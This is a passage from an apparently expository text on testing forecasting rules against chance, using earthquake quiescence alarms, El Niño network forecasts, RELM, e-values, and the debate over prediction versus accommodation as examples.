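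The search covered quiet periods of 7 to 13 years, distances of 50 to 100 km and alarms lasting 4 to 8 years, which makes 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 versions of the rule. Eight target earthquakes, of magnitude 7.5 up to 8.5, struck between 1988 and 2014.

Fifteen versions had p-values below 5%. Ten of these required 9 years of quiet and caught seven or eight of the eight earthquakes, but kept 50–70% of the space and time under alarm. The other five required 10 to 12 years of quiet and caught five or six earthquakes with 27–39% under alarm. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.3, so a large earthquake was roughly twice as likely as usual during an alarm.

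Katsumata and Nakatani knew that tuning a rule on eight earthquakes could produce this result by luck, so they split the record in two. Each part had four target earthquakes, although the early part lasted 7 years and the late part 20. They chose the best versions of the rule on one part and tested them on the other, then swapped the parts.

| Learning part | Versions with p below 5% in the learning part | Gain of the chosen versions there | Their gain in the other part |
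|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2014 | 0 of 210 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 1988–1994 | 9 of 210 | often above 3 | lower for all, about 1 in the worst group |

With four earthquakes, a p-value below 5% requires catching all four with less than 47% of the space and time under alarm, or three with less than 25%. No version met this standard on the late part. Katsumata and Nakatani relaxed it to a p-value below 15% and a prediction rate above one half, and eight versions qualified. On the early part, most of these missed one earthquake that struck six years after the quiet had lasted long enough to raise an alarm. Most of the eight had alarms of only 4 or 5 years because all four late earthquakes had come within four years. The gain stayed at about 2 because the alarms covered less of the early part, which made up for the extra miss.

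The swapped experiment went wrong because four events were too few to show which features of the quiet were typical and which were accidental. Three of the four early earthquakes followed at least 12 years of quiet, so a version that required 12 years caught those three with few alarms and scored excellently. Only one of the four late earthquakes came within the usual seven-year alarm after such a long quiet, so the strictest versions caught one and did no better than guessing. Versions with eight-year alarms caught one more. The least selective versions, which had the lowest gains in the learning part, did best on the later earthquakes.

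### Weighing the quiet rule

Katsumata and Nakatani admit that the rule failed formal validation, but they argue that the gain of about 2 on all eight earthquakes is probably real. Most of the 15 successful versions required 9 years of quiet, and only one required the 12 years that had been misleading in the swapped experiment. The successful versions also had similar settings, as expected if the effect is real, and they resembled the versions chosen on the late part alone, whose gain persisted on the early part.

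These points are reasonable but weaker than they seem. The settings chosen on the late part resemble those chosen on the whole record partly because four of the eight earthquakes are the same. Neighbouring versions also succeed together, because a five-year alarm covers every place and time that the matching four-year alarm covers. The gain that held up is weak evidence too. With three hits in four and a gain of 2, the alarms covered about 37% of the space and time, and guessing with the same coverage would do at least as well 15% of the time.

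The failure is equally weak evidence against the rule. A rule that really catches 75% of large earthquakes with 37.5% of the space and time under alarm would have to catch all four earthquakes to pass, which would happen 32% of the time.

Katsumata and Nakatani did not correct the full result for having tested 210 versions. At the 5% level, up to 10 or 11 worthless versions would pass on average, and 15 versions passed. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 210 = 0.00024. Eight hits out of eight would meet that threshold only if alarms covered no more than 35% of the space and time, and seven hits would need 23% or less. The versions with seven or eight hits covered 50–70%, so their p-values are far above the threshold.

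This correction is too strict for versions that overlap so heavily. The reported gains imply that the best p-value was about 0.01, which would remain significant after correcting for about five independent tries. The result therefore depends on whether the 210 overlapping versions, with three adjustable settings, amount to more than five independent tries. They probably do, but checking requires rerunning the search on randomly placed target earthquakes. This would take little work because the 210 alarm maps already exist.

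The search also went beyond the 210 versions. *Long-term earthquake forecast based on the seismic quiescence*, an earlier conference abstract on the method, describes earthquake lists covering 22 years instead of 15. In 2017 Katsumata had already found long quiet periods before the great earthquakes of 1994, 2003 and 2011 in the same region. The first two are among the eight targets, so the idea came partly from earthquakes in the sample used to test it.

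Katsumata and Nakatani excluded the 2011 magnitude 9.1 earthquake from the targets. More than 20 years of quiet preceded it, too long to detect with 15-year lists, and they considered it unfair to count a technical limit as a miss. Their reasoning makes sense as seismology, but the tested rule raised no valid alarm for the largest earthquake in the region, and they knew this when they excluded it. Counting it as a miss would change eight hits out of eight to eight out of nine and raise the best p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.04, before any correction for the search.

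A small gain is therefore possible but unproven. Nakatani and Kawakata's summary is more favourable. It reports a gain of about 2 and stable settings under cross-validation, and notes that the rule misses some earthquakes and raises false alarms. It does not mention that the validation result was not statistically significant.

### Waiting for more events

New events are the cleanest evidence, but they take a long time to accumulate. The last eight target earthquakes took 27 years, so the next eight would arrive around 2041. Katsumata and Nakatani calculate that with eight earthquakes in each part, a version of the rule could pass by catching seven with half of the space and time under alarm, or five with a quarter. Even then, a rule with a true catch rate of 75% and 37.5% of the space and time under alarm would pass only about two times in three.

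Conditions can also change during a long wait. A town that needs a century of floods to test its rule will probably have built a dam or paved over fields by then, and a rule that once worked might no longer work because of those changes.

The pressure to count any event that seems to fit also grows. In July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Kamchatka. Nanjo, Yazbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake*, report about 20 years of quiet beforehand, within 100 km of where it began. This earthquake does not test the 2021 rule, although it looks like the ninth success. Its magnitude is above the limit of 8.5, and the researchers drew the circle and looked for earlier quiet only after the earthquake had happened.

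Nanjo and colleagues also defined quiet differently, as fewer earthquakes than a statistical model predicts from the earlier record. They estimate that the quiet began sometime between 2002 and 2008. The area had a swarm with magnitudes up to 6.1 in May 2013 and a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in 2024. They compare this quiet with those before large earthquakes to the north in 1997 and to the south in 2006, but those lasted only a year or two. If quiet spells of 1 year and 20 years both count, almost any earthquake will follow one.

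### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a target event adds events to the sample. Katsumata and Nakatani did this because Katsumata's earlier work had concerned earthquakes of magnitude 8.25 and above, which are too few for a useful test. But the added events may be harder to predict. The gain exceeded 5 for the three targets of magnitude 8 or more, but no version reached significance for the five between 7.5 and 8.

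If the measured gains are accurate, lowering the threshold made the test weaker. At the same alarm fraction, a gain of 2 exceeds chance by a quarter as much as a gain of 5 does, so detecting it takes roughly 16 times as many events. The lower threshold provided less than three times as many. However, the gain of 5 is based on three earthquakes and may be due to luck.

Lowering the threshold has another limit when the record consists of whole years. Suppose the flood analyst lowers the gauge mark until 8 of the 20 archive years count as flood years, but the rule still raises 5 alarms. A guesser would now score four or more hits 5.8% of the time, so the rule would need five out of five. With a gain of 2, each alarm would be right 80% of the time, and all five would be right 33% of the time. Doubling the number of floods has raised the power only from 31% to 33%. The rule would also have to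 raise more alarms to benefit from the extra floods.

Passing a test on moderate events is little evidence that a rule can predict extreme ones, unless the rule behaves the same way for both. Bódai (2015), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, found three views in earlier work: that stronger extremes are easier to predict, that they are harder, and that it depends on the system. He tested this on about five million data points simulated from a simple three-variable model of the atmosphere. He used past values to estimate the chance that a variable would exceed a threshold, and raised an alarm when that chance was high.

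Bódai divided past values into groups and counted how often an extreme followed. Stronger events were usually easier to predict, but only when he readjusted how finely he divided the values for each threshold. When he kept the same division for every threshold, stronger events were harder to predict at some lead times. In some versions of the model, the score also worsened at the highest thresholds, which he attributes to too few cases. He notes that extremes might still be harder to predict with weather models that have errors.

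Readjusting requires extreme events, so it is easy with millions of data points and nearly impossible with eight floods. Real earthquake rules also change with the size of the target. Nakatani and Kawakata describe a rule that raises alarms after unusual heat readings from satellites. The alarms covered a radius of 380 km for earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more and 623 km for 6.5 or more. The gain was above 4 for both, but a rule tuned on the smaller earthquakes would have used the wrong radius for the larger ones. Another rule, based on how closely small earthquakes near Tonga follow the tides, had a gain of about 1.7 for magnitude 6.5 and above, and its gain tended to rise with the size of the target.

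The flood analyst can still use moderate floods to discard bad rules. A rule that cannot predict a 4.6-metre flood probably cannot predict a 5-metre one either, unless a different process, such as melting snow, causes the larger floods. If a rule passes, the analyst has to report that it passed on moderate floods, and still has to test it on 5-metre floods.

### Pooling regions

An analyst who cannot wait could apply the rule unchanged to other towns. Ten towns with 4 floods each have 40 floods, which would be plenty if they were independent. But one storm can flood several towns. If the outcomes in m towns have a correlation of ρ with one another, a total of n floods carries about as much information as

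n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 floods count as about 7. Towns on distant rivers give more information, but they also differ more from the town that wants the forecast.

Pooling can also make a worthless rule look skillful. Suppose one town had 2 flood years in 20 and another had 10 in 20, and a worthless rule raised 2 alarms in the first and 10 in the second. It would average 0.2 hits in the first town and 5 in the second, or 5.2 hits on 12 floods, a prediction rate of 43%. The pooled alarm fraction is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, so the rule appears to have a gain of 1.4. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the expected hits for each town separately and adding them up, so that each town's alarms are compared only with random guesses in the same town.

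Even a correct pooled gain is an average, so it may not hold in every town. If the rule has a gain of 3 in half the towns and 1 in the rest, the pooled gain is about 2, and a town in the second half that relied on it would adopt a useless rule. The quiet rule's gain may vary between places. Nakatani and Kawakata report that some quiet periods in South America ended in a swarm of earthquakes instead of a large one. In the Vrancea region of Romania, a marked quiet period came before only one of three large earthquakes. The Vrancea earthquakes occur deep inside a plate instead of where two plates meet, so whether they belong in the same sample is debatable. The analyst should decide that before looking at the results.

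### Using both halves in turn

Katsumata and Nakatani's swapped experiments test the rule on all eight earthquakes without any new data. To get a single p-value from them, the analyst needs an automatic way to pick one version from each learning part, because otherwise choosing among the good versions becomes another search.

Choosing the version with the highest gain on the early earthquakes would have selected one of the strictest versions, which then caught one of the four late earthquakes with about 25% under alarm. A typical version chosen on the late earthquakes caught three of the four early ones with about 37% under alarm. Together, the two versions caught four of the eight earthquakes, and guessing would do at least as well about 22% of the time.

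Cross-validation that leaves out one earthquake at a time would help, because the analyst could search the other seven each time instead of permanently setting events aside for validation. The rounds would share most of their search data, so their results would not be fully independent. The test would also still have only eight hits or misses, which would limit its power.

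## Forecasts published before the events

The people who designed a rule may already know how an old record turned out, however carefully an analyst divides it. A prospective test avoids this problem by using only forecasts fixed and published before the events.

Publishing a forecast before the event also prevents its author from quietly dropping it if it fails. Bunde, Ludescher and Schellnhuber (2024), in *Evaluation of the real-time El Niño forecasts by the climate network approach*, point out that researchers publish a new algorithm only if it worked on both the learning data and the later data they held back to check it. Readers never see the algorithms that failed.

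### What to fix in advance

To test the flood rule on the next 20 years, the analyst would deposit a dated document with five entries.

| Entry | What the flood analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Rule | Alarm for the next calendar year if October–December rainfall at three named hill gauges exceeds 400 millimetres |
| Target event | A reading above 5 metres at the town gauge, in the river authority's final data |
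| Alarm window | 1 January to 31 December, with "alarm" or "no alarm" published by 5 January every year |
| Scoring | Hits given the number of alarms, compared with drawing years from a hat and with an alarm after every flood year |
| End date | 31 December of the twentieth year, whatever the results so far |

Publishing "no alarm" as well as "alarm" prevents later arguments about what a missing forecast meant. The document should also cover what happens if the authority moves the gauge or corrects its readings. Only about four floods will occur in twenty years, so the analyst should state beforehand that a failure will be weak evidence against the rule.

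### An alarm for El Niño one year ahead

El Niño is an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that brings floods to some regions and drought to others. By the traditional definition, an El Niño occurs when the Oceanic Niño Index stays at 0.5°C or more for at least five months in a row. The index is a three-month average of how far sea surface temperature in part of the equatorial Pacific is above normal. Most forecasts do poorly before spring, which limits reliable warning to about six months. In 2012 Ludescher, Bunde and others proposed a rule that forecasts whether an El Niño will start in the following calendar year.

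The rule compares air temperatures at 14 grid points in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific with those at 193 points elsewhere in the Pacific. For each of the 2,702 pairs, it correlates a year of daily temperatures, shifting one series against the other by up to 200 days. The strength of the link between two points is the number of standard deviations by which the highest correlation exceeds the average. The average strength of all the links usually rises in the year before an El Niño and falls once it starts. The rule gives an alarm when this average rises above a threshold while the latest value of the index is below 0.5°C.

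The team learned the threshold from 1950–1980 data, for which values between 2.815 and 2.834 worked best. It then used data from 1981–2011 to calculate hindcasts, which are forecasts made afterwards for past years. The rule raised 8 alarms for the 30 years from 1982 to 2011, and 6 were correct. It missed 3 of the 9 onsets. Choosing 8 of the 30 years at random would give at least 6 correct alarms with probability 0.003, which would still be significant at the 5% level after correcting for a search through about 16 independent rules.

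These hindcasts were not a clean validation sample, because the team also used them to find which thresholds in the range did best (2.815 to 2.826). The higher thresholds did only slightly worse, so this step cannot have raised the score much. The design of the network is a bigger concern, because every El Niño up to 2011 had already happened when the researchers chose the grid points, the one-year window and the 200-day limit. The hindcasts show that a threshold from one period carried over to the next, but not how many other designs someone would have dropped if the hindcasts had gone badly.

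The choice of threshold mattered later. *Very early warning signal for El Niño in 2020* (Ludescher, Bunde and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average crossed the band between 2.815 and 2.826 in November 2017. The researchers counted this as an alarm for 2018, and the alarm was correct.

| Year | Network's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, 2013 | No onset | No onset |
| 2014 | Onset | Onset late in the year |
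| 2015–2017 | No onset | No new onset; the 2014 event lasted until 2016 |
| 2018 | Onset | Onset in October |
| 2019 | No onset | No onset |
| 2020 | Onset (80%) | No onset; La Niña, the cold phase, followed |
| 2021, 2022 | No onset | No onset |
| 2023 | Onset | Onset in May |
| 2024, 2025 | No onset | No onset |
| 2026 | No onset (91.4%) | Onset in the spring |

Some of the correct forecasts of "no onset" were harder than they look. In August 2012 the official forecast still gave El Niño a three in four chance, and in the spring of 2017 most models predicted one. But the team chose these two years because other forecasters had been wrong, and the opposite happened in 2026.

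### Two p-values for twelve forecasts

Bunde and colleagues tested the 12 forecasts issued from 2011 to 2022, which covered 2012 to 2023. The first null hypothesis is random guessing. An El Niño started in 12 of the 43 years from 1981 to 2023, so the guesser predicts an onset each year with probability q = 12/43, or 0.279. The 12 years contained 3 onsets and 9 years without one. The guesser gets them all right with probability q³(1 − q)⁹, or 0.0011. The network had one false alarm, which could have fallen in any of the 9 years without an onset, and a guesser produces a record of that kind with probability 9q⁴(1 − q)⁸, or 0.0040. Together,

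p = 9q⁴(1 − q)⁸ + q³(1 − q)⁹ = 0.0051

The second null hypothesis allows for the spacing of events. Since 1981, no new El Niño has started in a year that followed a December with El Niño conditions. A guesser who knows this gets 2015, 2016 and 2019 right without any skill, which leaves 9 years with 3 onsets. An onset came in 12 of the 29 years since 1981 in which one was possible, so the guessing probability rises to q₁ = 12/29, or 0.414, and

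p = 6q₁⁴(1 − q₁)⁵ + q₁³(1 − q₁)⁶ = 0.015

This guesser's number of alarms varies, and many sets of guesses score badly only because they contain too many or too few alarms. A guesser who raises exactly four alarms, as the network did, is harder to beat. Four alarms placed at random in 12 years catch all three onsets with probability 9/495, or 0.018. If the alarms avoid the three years in which no onset was possible, the probability is 6/126, or 0.048.

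It is also doubtful whether the forecast for 2012 should count, because the method first appeared in 2012, after that forecast was due. Without that forecast, the first p-value rises from 0.0051 to 0.0065.

### The forecast for 2026

In *Climate network and complexity approach predict neutral ENSO event for 2025*, Ludescher, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave a 91.2% chance that no El Niño would start in 2025, and none did. That made 13 correct forecasts out of 14. For 2026 the team's two methods disagreed (Ludescher, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026*). The network gave no alarm, a forecast that was 91.4% reliable based on past experience. The second method, which measures how disordered temperatures are within the El Niño region, gave a 71.4% chance of a weak El Niño, with a peak of about 0.84°C.

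The two methods had disagreed in this way in six earlier years, and an El Niño had started in two of them. The team added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard correction for small samples, and got a probability of 3 in 8, or 37.5%. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gave a probability of 61% for August to October.

El Niño began in the spring of 2026. NOAA's current index reached 2.0°C for August to October, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization's press release *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) calls it the strongest event since modern records began in 1950. The network failed to forecast the event, while the second method forecast the onset correctly but greatly underestimated the strength.

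| Forecasts for | Correct | Random guessing | Random, four alarms | No onset after an El Niño December | The same, four alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | 11 of 12 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| 2012–2025 | 13 of 14 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 2012–2026 | 13 of 15 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.088 |

One miss made every p-value at least 2.5 times as large, and the record is no longer significant at 5% under the strictest comparison. The miss had such a large effect because there were only 4 onsets in 15 years. The network probably has some skill, but the evidence for it is modest.

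### Changes to the rule and to the event

The team changed its rule in December 2022, after noticing that each of the three false alarms, in 1994, 2004 and 2019, came in a year when the index later reached 0.5°C. Under the new version, an alarm stands only if the index stays below 0.5°C until the end of December. The new version is correct for all 12 forecasts, with p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0029. These results are not prospective, because the team designed the change to remove those false alarms. The new version would also have cancelled two correct alarms from the learning period, in 1957 and 1976.

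The new version has had one success. In January 2023 the average crossed the threshold, which under the old rule was an alarm for an El Niño starting in 2024. The new rule cancelled the alarm after an El Niño began in May 2023, and none began in 2024. But the assumption that no El Niño starts in the year after an El Niño December would also have been right. The published record combines 12 forecasts from the old rule with later ones from the new rule, which is fair because it counts each forecast as issued. If the team had kept the old rule, the record would contain five alarms with three hits, and the probability of randomly placed alarms doing as well would be 0.077 instead of 0.033.

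The definition of an El Niño has also changed. According to Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026), an article on a private weather site, a routine change of baseline in January 2026 reclassified the winter of 2019–20 as a weak El Niño. That would add an onset in late 2019, when the network had forecast none, and the alarm for 2020 would still be false. A month later, NOAA replaced the index with one that subtracts the warming of the whole tropics. The Climate Prediction Center's *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* explains that a 30-year baseline does not keep up well with changing sea temperatures.

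The winter of 2019–20 does not count as an El Niño on the new index, which never exceeded 0.3°C that winter (Null 2026, *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities*). The same list classes 2025–26 as a weak La Niña. The Ludescher team had forecast neutral conditions for that winter with a probability of 69.6%, and in early 2026 it expected the forecast to be right on the old index. The forecast papers name the old index, so the forecasts should be scored on it. A forecaster who had not named an index could now choose whichever one made the forecast correct.

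### The RTP earthquake alarms

The developers of Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP) began issuing earthquake alarms in 2003. The algorithm searches for chains of small earthquakes close together in time and space, then checks the area around each chain for unusual activity over longer periods. If this activity exceeds enough of 64 thresholds, the algorithm declares an alarm that usually lasts nine months. The developers emailed their alarms to colleagues. *Risk and return*, an independent evaluation, covers 29 alarms and 14 target earthquakes in Japan, the western United States, Italy and the northern Pacific.

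Four of the alarms were hard to score. The developers first presented the earliest one in July 2003 as a successful hindcast of an earthquake that May, and gave neither a magnitude range nor a duration. When a magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck northern Japan in September, they counted the alarm as a success. A memo with the second alarm referred to a region "preparing for a major earthquake" without naming a period, and a magnitude 6.5 earthquake hit California that December. An Italian alarm set a threshold of 5.5 on a specified magnitude scale, and the earthquake that followed measured 5.2 on that scale but 5.7 on another. Because the data were delayed, the developers declared one alarm in Japan after the earthquake it would have predicted.

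The evaluators used a gambling score, in which each alarm stakes one credit of reputation. A failed alarm loses the credit, and a successful one wins (1 − p)/p credits, where p is the probability of success under a simple model of past earthquake rates. If that model is right, the average gain is zero. The second alarm had a p of 2.27%, so its success would win 43 credits, more than the 28 credits lost if all the other alarms failed. That is why RTP's skill was significant only when the evaluators counted the four disputed alarms.

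The score also leaves out the seven of 14 target earthquakes that fell outside every alarm, among them the magnitude 6.3 earthquake in Italy in April 2009. The evaluators treated the absence of an RTP alarm as no prediction, because its developers had never said it meant that no target earthquake would occur. If they had, the seven would count as misses.

### Seventeen forecasts on the same earthquakes

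Before the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment started, its organisers fixed the region (California and its surroundings), the earthquake catalogue, the minimum magnitude (4.95), the statistical tests and the dates (1 January 2006 to the end of 2010). Each team submitted the number of earthquakes it expected in each narrow magnitude band in each small cell of a map. A testing centre separate from the teams scored the forecasts.

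This format leaves no doubt about silence, because every cell has a number. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes in a cell and n occur, the cell adds

n ln λ − λ

to the forecast's score, apart from a term that is the same for every forecast. A forecast that expects 0.02 earthquakes where one occurs gains 0.68 over a rival that expected 0.01. Raising λ everywhere does not help, because the second term charges for every earthquake expected.

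By the end, 31 target earthquakes had occurred. Zechar, Schorlemmer and others reported in 2013 that the best of the 17 forecasts was by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It smoothed the locations of earthquakes as small as magnitude 2 since 1981, and contained no alarms or precursors. Several of the 31 were aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Baja California in April 2010, so there were fewer than 31 independent trials.

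Each rival forecast serves as a null hypothesis for the others, and a team cannot swap it for an easier one after seeing the results. Picking the best of 17 forecasts favors lucky ones, just as picking the best of 200 flood rules does, but here everyone knows how many forecasts were compared.

### Checking a running record

The El Niño forecasts have no end date, and the team has published a new p-value for its real-time record several times. It was 0.015 after 7 forecasts, 0.0051 after 12, 0.0040 after 13 and 0.0031 after 14. The team kept publishing after its false alarm for 2020, but a less careful forecaster could wait until the p-value fell below 5%, then stop and announce a success.

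Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often repeated checks produce a false positive, for a common test applied after each equal batch of data. When there is no real effect, at least one check gives a result "significant at 5%" in 14% of cases with 5 checks, 19% with 10 and 32% with 50. With unlimited checks, such a result is certain to appear eventually.

An end date solves this, but a town may not want to wait 20 years to drop a useless rule or adopt a good one. The alternative is a test based on betting, which remains valid whenever the tester stops. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it each year at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. If the onset probability is q under the null hypothesis and f according to the forecaster, the stake is multiplied by f/q after an onset and by (1 − f)/(1 − q) otherwise. Under the null hypothesis, the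 average multiplier is exactly 1.

Statisticians call such a stake an e-value. It averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Someone who starts a fair game with 1 and quits on reaching 20 still has 1 on average, so they can reach 20 at most one time in 20. A stake of 20 is therefore significant at the 5% level, however often the tester checked it.

The odds for the El Niño network come from the 30 hindcast years. El Niño started in 9 of them, so q is 0.3. An onset followed 6 of the 8 alarms, so f is 0.75 after an alarm. An onset also followed 3 of the 22 forecasts of "no onset", so f is 0.136 after one of those. A hit multiplies the stake by 2.5, a correct "no onset" by 1.23, a false alarm by 0.36 and a miss by 0.45.

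| Forecasts up to | Correct | p-value by the team's method | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 of 7 | 0.015 | 17.9 |
| 2023 | 11 of 12 | 0.0051 | 30.0 |
| 2024 | 12 of 13 | 0.0040 | 37.0 |
| 2025 | 13 of 14 | 0.0031 | 45.6 |
| 2026 | 13 of 15 | 0.013 | 20.7 |

A stake of 20.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.048, compared with 0.013 for a single test at a date fixed beforehand, because the betting can stop at any time. If the null hypothesis also rules out an onset after an El Niño December, the stake was 31.5 after 2025 and is now 9.6. Nobody registered these odds in 2011, so the calculation illustrates the method and adds no new evidence about the network.

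In 2022, Henzi and Ziegel developed e-values of this kind to compare two forecasters who issue probabilities. Their null hypothesis is that one forecaster is never expected to beat the other, so rejecting it may mean only that the forecaster was better some of the time. Choe and Ramdas instead track the average difference in score so far and give a range for it that holds at all times simultaneously. Their method suits a town that wants to know which of two forecasters has done better overall.

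### One success among many forecasters

A test that is valid at any stopping time still assumes that the tester chose the forecaster before seeing the results. Bunde and colleagues mention 26 operational El Niño forecasts, 17 from physical models and 9 from statistical ones. If all 26 forecasters had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would match the network's 12-year record is 12.5%. With 135 guessers, it would be about 50%. After correcting for picking the best forecaster, a p-value of 0.0051 stays below 5% only if there were 10 or fewer to pick from.

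This kind of selection could easily happen with the 2026 El Niño. US CLIVAR's *Simple ocean-based model shows El Niño forecast skill* describes a model, based on sea-surface temperature and sea level, that pointed to a strong event. An April forecast from CCR, a climate research centre at the University of Wisconsin, gave a chance above 80% that the index would exceed 2°C late in the year. These forecasts deserve credit, but spring forecasts of El Niño have often failed. Bunde and colleagues cite a finding that climate models got the direction of change wrong in half of the eight springs from 2011 to 2018. A model that predicted strong warming every April would look skilful in 2026, so its record has to include its forecasts for 2012 and 2017.

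Selection can also happen within one team. When two of its methods disagree about a year, one will turn out to be right, and the team can later cite only that one. Ludescher and colleagues avoided this for 2026 by publishing both forecasts and a combined probability. Short accounts of a record are less reliable than full ones. The abstract of *Predicting ENSO dynamics with network & complexity analyses* (Ludescher, Meng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the correct forecasts for 2023 and 2025 but omits the false alarm for 2020 and the forecast for 2026, though the team's longer papers report both.

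A public register would solve most of this if forecasters had to enter every method before the first event and could not remove any afterwards. A reader could then divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of entries. Without a register, it is safest to ignore the success that drew attention to the forecaster and count only later forecasts.

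## Whether a reason behind the rule adds evidence

A rule can pass a fair test and still be more likely worthless than real. A town deciding whether to rely on a rule needs the probability that the rule is real given its results, which the p-value does not provide. That probability depends on the test and on the share of candidate rules that are real, and that share may be different among rules with a physical or economic reason behind them.

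### From the p-value to the probability that a rule is real

Let π be the share of candidate rules that are real, w the power of the test and α its significance level. Then

share of passing rules that are real = πw ÷ (πw + (1 − π)α)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate rules are real. A test with 80% power at the 5% significance level passes, on average, 8 of the real rules and 49.5 of the 990 worthless ones, so only 14% of the passing rules are real. A second, independent test with the same power and significance level keeps, on average, 6.4 of the 8 real rules and about 2.5 of the worthless ones, so 72% of the remaining rules are real.

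| Real rules among 1,000 candidates | Share real after one test | Share real after a validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 14% | 72% |
| 100 | 64% | 97% |
| 500 | 94% | 99.6% |

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a rule is real by w ÷ α, which is 16 here, whatever the odds were before.

For the flood rule, the exact number of hits can replace the pass-or-fail result. A real rule that catches 75% of floods has a 0.31 probability of catching exactly 6 of 8, while a worthless rule with 10 alarms has a 0.0012 probability. Six hits therefore multiply the odds that the rule is real by about 260. The probability that it is real is then 57% if one candidate in 200 is real, 21% if one in 1,000 is, and under 3% if one in 10,000 is. The 3 hits on the 4 archive floods multiply the odds by another 14, raising these probabilities to 95%, 78% and 26%.

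These numbers overstate the case for the rule, because 75% is the rate it scored in the search. If real rules catch only half of all floods, the 21% falls to 8%. The size of the search does not appear in the formula, but it affects the starting share. If only one or two real rules exist for the weather around the town, adding more candidates lowers that share.

### A reason as a filter

Many scientists trust a rule more if it has a known mechanism. In the formula, a mechanism adds evidence only if it raises the starting share of real rules. Suppose a hydrologist strikes out every candidate with no physical link to floods before anyone tests the 1,000 candidates, and keeps 8 of the 10 real rules and 198 of the 990 worthless ones. The starting share rises from 1% to 3.9%, and the share of real rules among those that pass rises from 14% to 39%. However, the two real rules that the hydrologist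 struck out will never be tested.

The filter multiplies the odds that a rule is real by 4 because it keeps 80% of the real rules but only 20% of the worthless ones. If a hydrologist kept both kinds at the same rate, the list would be shorter, but 1% of the rules on it would still be real.

A reason that the analyst thinks of after the search is much weaker evidence. Once the search has picked the rainfall rule, the analyst can easily explain that a wet autumn soaks the ground and fills the reservoirs. If the search had picked dry autumns instead, the analyst could have explained that baked ground sheds water. If the analyst can find a story for every real rule and for nine in ten worthless ones, finding one multiplies the odds that the rule is real by 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, which raises the probability from 14% to 15%.

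### Prediction against accommodation

Philosophers have long disputed whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "accommodation" for the second case and "predictivism" for the view that predictions give more support. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, names Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among the predictivists. Others, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, thought the evidence was equally strong either way.

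Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to overfitting, or fitting a theory to chance features of one data set. Their argument has four steps when applied to a forecasting rule.

1. Every record mixes a lasting pattern with noise, and a flexible enough rule can fit both.
2. Someone who had the whole record may have fitted the noise, and a close fit does not reveal whether they did.
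3. Someone who built a rule on part of the record and then forecast the rest cannot have fitted the noise in the rest. If they had fitted the noise in the first part, the forecasts would probably have been poor.
4. Good forecasts are therefore evidence against overfitting, and a rule free of overfitting is more likely to hold in future.

The second step holds only if the reader can't tell how much the analyst overfitted. If the analyst publishes the search program and reruns it on shuffled flood data, a reader can judge the overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober accept this, and suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods fail to guard against overfitting. An analyst who guards against it and uses the whole record may find a better rule, because the rule is fitted to more data.

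The third step depends on how many people made forecasts. Andrew Chen's *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) restates an argument that goes back to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Imre Lakatos. If researchers write down all their theories before seeing any data, but readers hear only about the one that fits best, those readers get the same theory as if one researcher had looked at the data first and chosen the best fit.

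Maher's defence of prediction is about the forecaster rather than the theory. If someone names the results of 99 coin tosses beforehand and gets them all right, most people would trust that person's call on the hundredth, but not the call of someone who wrote down the same 99 results after watching the tosses. The successful predictions are evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method, even if nobody else knows what it is.

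John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, replies that it does not matter in itself whether the theory or the fact came first. He holds that a fact fails to support a theory when the theorist used that fact to adjust the theory. Harker (2008), in *On the Predilections for Predictions*, goes further, arguing that predictivism has an extremely limited role in confirming theories.

Worrall's position fits the flood rule well, since the archive years were a fair test even though they came before the analyst's own record. But a reader can check the date of a published forecast more easily than what an analyst knew. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, discusses a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. Most people would call that cheating, which makes sense only if prediction carries some extra weight, at least as a sign of how the scientist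 worked.

### Published stock predictors and mined ones

Finance researchers have published around 200 characteristics of companies, such as asset growth, that predict which shares will do better than others. Researchers gave reasons for these predictors, and there are now years of later data to check them on. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, asked whether the published predictors do better on later data than predictors found by a blind search.

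Chen and colleagues tested 199 published predictors. For each one, they searched about 29,000 ratios built from company accounts, over the same years as the original paper. Each predictor or ratio defined a strategy that bought the shares at one end of a ranking and sold those at the other. They kept every ratio whose average return was at least two standard errors from zero, roughly the 5% level, which left about 6,000 mined ratios to compare with each published predictor. They scaled all the returns to average 1% a month in the original period and then followed them after it ended.

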